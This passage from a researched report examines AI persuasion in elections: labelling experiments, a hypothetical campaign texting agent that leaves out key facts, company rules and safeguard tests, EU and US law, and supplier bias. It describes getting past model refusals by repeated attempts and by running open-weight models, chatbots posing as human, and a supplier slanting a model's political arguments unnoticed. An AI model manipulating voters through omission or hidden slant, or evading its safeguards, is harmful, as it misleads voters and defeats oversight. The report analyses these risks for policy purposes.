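Even perfect detection would protect voters only if someone acted on the result. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested the most common proposal, telling readers that AI wrote the message. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a machine-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

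Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label may therefore have made the messages slightly less persuasive, but a large loss is very unlikely. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so most had not ignored it. The AI label also did not change how accurate participants thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

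The label called the model an "expert", which may have offset some distrust, and a plainer label might have a larger effect. Noels and colleagues describe mixed results from other experiments, including one in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an AI label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though strong arguments partly made up for it. In conversations, however, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no detectable difference between a chatbot that admitted to being an AI and one that claimed to be human.

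Labels have a clearer effect on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely explanation is that a photograph of ballots floating in a river is evidence only if someone really took it, while an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A label therefore removes the reason to believe the photograph but leaves the argument's quality unchanged.

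Posts from fake neighbours are more like the photograph than the argument, because they persuade through who seems to be speaking. A notice that one operator runs all five accounts should therefore weaken synthetic consensus more than an "AI-generated" label weakens a policy message. Gallegos and colleagues did not test this, since their messages were not attributed to a named person or account.

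Labels can also do harm by discrediting accurate information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people distrusted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because readers assumed the headlines were entirely AI-written.

### True, machine-written and one-sided

Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages before showing them to anyone, so a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct. The messages still argued for only one side, and people moved towards it by almost ten points.

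A hypothetical county is voting on a sales tax to pay for buses. A campaign's texting agent, which openly says it is an AI, tells a voter that the tax would cost an average household $180 a year, that a fifth fewer people ride the buses than in 2019, and that a neighbouring county's bus project went over budget. All three statements are true, but the agent does not mention that the number of riders has risen for two years, or that the only bus route to the hospital will close if the tax fails.

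Even if every detection tool worked correctly, the voter would still not know about the hospital route. A detector would identify the text as machine-written and an AI label would disclose it, but the agent has already told the voter this. A fact-checker would confirm all three claims, and a search for coordination would find one campaign speaking in its own name.

As in the invented story about Reed's election, the problem is what the message leaves out, and tests for false claims cover only what it contains. A test for omissions would flag almost every campaign leaflet written by people, because campaigns argue for one side. In a public debate the other side can supply the missing facts, but in a private text conversation the voter has to think to ask for them.

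## Laws, company policies and limits built into models

Whether the bus-tax campaign could run its texting agent would depend partly on whose model it used and where it operated. OpenAI prohibits campaign chatbots that talk with the public, while Anthropic's election rules mostly target deception. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Where no such law applies, the agent could introduce itself as Jenny without saying that it is a virtual assistant.

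### Rules trained into the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group but allows persuasion aimed at a broad audience. ChatGPT may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, but should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it should give him general arguments and relevant information without tailoring the appeal to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored appeal by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that neither users nor developers can override "root" rules like this one.

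The rule targets personalisation, which added very little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A texting agent that made the same fact-heavy case for the bus tax to every voter would comply with the rule and keep nearly all of its persuasive effect.

Models also break their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent for following OpenAI's rules, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better.

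Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports the company's own tests before the midterms. Anthropic gave two models 300 harmful requests, such as requests to write election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests to write campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In simulated conversations that worked step by step towards an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent.

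An operator who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, 12 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the monitoring that Anthropic adds when it releases a model might detect repeated ones.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction. The protection therefore comes much more from the models' refusals than from any lack of ability.

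People who run open-weight models on their own computers can remove those refusals, and no company can monitor what the models write there. European law exempts developers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is capable enough to pose that risk, unless its developer shows otherwise.

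### When persuasion counts as a severe risk

The leading companies also test models for dangerous abilities before release, but they disagree about whether to count persuasion as one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated persuasion risk from low to critical, alongside risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risk categories the company tracks. It now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Election persuasion fits the last criterion poorly because it takes time and opponents can respond, although a certified result is hard to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on use in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported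 that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, objected that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion even as a "research category", its label for risks it is still learning to measure. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

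Google DeepMind, by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Before releasing such a model, DeepMind must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It can consider whether rival models are just as capable and less protected.

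DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a "substantial" change. The effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months, and either number could be relevant. A texting agent that won a few hundred votes across a state would probably fall far short of severe harm, even if those votes decided the race.

### What suppliers allow on their accounts

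OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* would rule out the bus-tax agent. It prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots, automated campaign texts, and messages written for particular groups of voters, even when a person reviews them. These limits apply to every user, including volunteers with no official role. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to plan events, summarise polls or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt.

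Enforcement depends on OpenAI noticing the campaign, because the model will often write the campaign's material. GPT-5.4 argued political positions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In 2023 a *Washington Post* investigation, described in Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, found it easy to get ChatGPT to produce banned material. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that detection has improved since 2024 and that the company can close the accounts of users who break the rules. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements in ChatGPT.

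A vendor that lost its OpenAI account could move to another supplier. Under Anthropic's election update, customers may not use Claude for deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, or misleading claims about voting. An agent that admits to being an AI and makes only true claims would not obviously break these rules. Bernard (2026) found that Perplexity prohibits campaign use and that xAI had no clear election policy (*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

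### What the law requires of campaigns and their vendors

The European Union's AI Act covers both the agent and the text it writes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changed several of the Act's dates. The table takes the current dates from *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, and from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It also includes the older ban described in Democracy Reporting International's *AI Act Comes into Force*.

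| Rule | Applies from | Effect on a campaign texting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative techniques | February 2025 | Probably none if it argues openly |
| Duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI | 2 August 2026 | The opening text must say so |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | Little, because the code of practice exempts short texts from watermarking |
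| Duties for "high-risk" systems | 2 December 2027 | The vendor must assess risks before selling it |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, and doing so only in the terms and conditions is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but breaking the underlying duty can cost a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In an Irish referendum on the same bus tax, voters would therefore learn from the first text that a machine was writing for the campaign, but they would still not learn about the hospital route.

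A separate duty to label AI-written text on public issues would not help them either. The duty covers only published text, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the guidelines exclude a chatbot reply seen only by the person who asked. Even published text is exempt if a competent person has properly reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for it.

The high-risk category covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", which describes the texting agent exactly. The purpose, according to *Recital 62* of the Act, is to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) argues that having to show intention makes it very difficult to classify AI applications as high-risk. An ordinary chatbot that shifts votes through slanted answers would be hard to include,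 because its developer sells it as a general assistant.

The EU also regulates political advertising, whether a person or a machine writes it. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor. Online advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use personal data for targeting, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. The regulation does not cover unpaid personal opinions, which gives anyone running fake accounts that pose as neighbours a reason to present paid messages as personal opinions.

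US federal law restricts phone calls that use AI-generated voices. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The ruling would restrict a campaign's AI agent that phoned voters, but not one that wrote to them, although older limits on automatic dialling can apply to texts.

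By 2025 more than two dozen states had laws against deceptive election *deepfakes*, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. California passed two of the broadest in 2024. One required large platforms to remove or label such material, and the other restricted its distribution. The creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged them in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the second because it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

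The proposed federal Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. OpenAI supports the bill. Bernard points out that the bill does not appear to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content. Neither the bill nor the California laws would have affected a written conversation about bus routes. A New Jersey proposal comes closer to covering one, because it would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information.

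### Help for the voter

Companies can also try to improve what voters read. OpenAI now adds registration rules, deadlines and polling places from the nonprofit Democracy Works to ChatGPT's answers in the United States. Anthropic shows a banner on Claude.ai that points to the same organisation's voter website.

The difference could matter to an Arizona voter who asks how long they have to fix a rejected signature, the question on which five of six models gave an old deadline. ChatGPT could use the current rule in its answer if the data covers that deadline. Claude's banner sits beside the answer, so a wrong deadline would stay on the screen and the voter would have to click to discover the mistake. Products that other companies build on Claude may not show the banner.

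Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 percent of more than 600 questions about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent. A search does not guarantee a correct answer, as the errors in the audits show.

### Who decides what a model may argue

Opponents of strict limits point out that campaigns exist to persuade people. A ban on machine-written persuasion covers accurate arguments as well as false ones, and in the largest experiment 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were accurate. It also hurts candidates without staff the most. An incumbent can pay someone to write separate letters to retirees and parents, but a challenger who asks ChatGPT for the same letters breaks OpenAI's rules, even if she checks every word. A general ban would also have prohibited Ace Parsi's texting agent in West Virginia.

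The benefit of such a ban looks small by comparison, because the Wisconsin agent probably gained few votes. The California case also shows that a law written against deception can apply to parody.

People who distrust the companies reply that someone already restricts what models argue. For example, GPT-5.2 usually did not promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, while three rival models usually did. Many people would welcome that restriction, but a supplier could use similar training to make a model argue one side of a ballot measure badly, and a campaign using the model might never notice.

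Suppose a state votes on a special tax on data centres. The companies that make the best models would pay it, directly or through higher prices, and both campaigns would probably be using those models. One of these companies could affect the vote without banning either campaign, by letting its assistant describe the tax's costs in more detail than its benefits. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that a strong enough slant can sway people's decisions.

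Anthropic tries to guard against this by checking whether Claude engages as fully with one political side as with the other. Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent. The company published its method and data, so anyone can repeat the test. But two equally long and careful answers may not be equally persuasive. All four models in the November 2025 comparison had a larger effect when arguing the liberal side, although the participants may explain that difference.

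Bans are hardest to justify for texting agents, because few people reply to them and a law can require the sponsor to identify itself while still letting small campaigns use the agents. An AI label alone would do little to weaken the agents' arguments, but if voters knew who sent the messages, they would at least know whose omissions to look for.

The worry about suppliers matters more for general assistants, which have a far larger audience. Disclosure adds little there, because people who open ChatGPT already know that they are using an AI. Outside researchers could instead ask each model to argue both sides of the same ballot measures and measure how much each argument changes people's views, which would not restrict anyone's speech. *SpecEval* shows that outsiders can already check companies against their published rules, but a company with no clear election policy gives them little to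 check.
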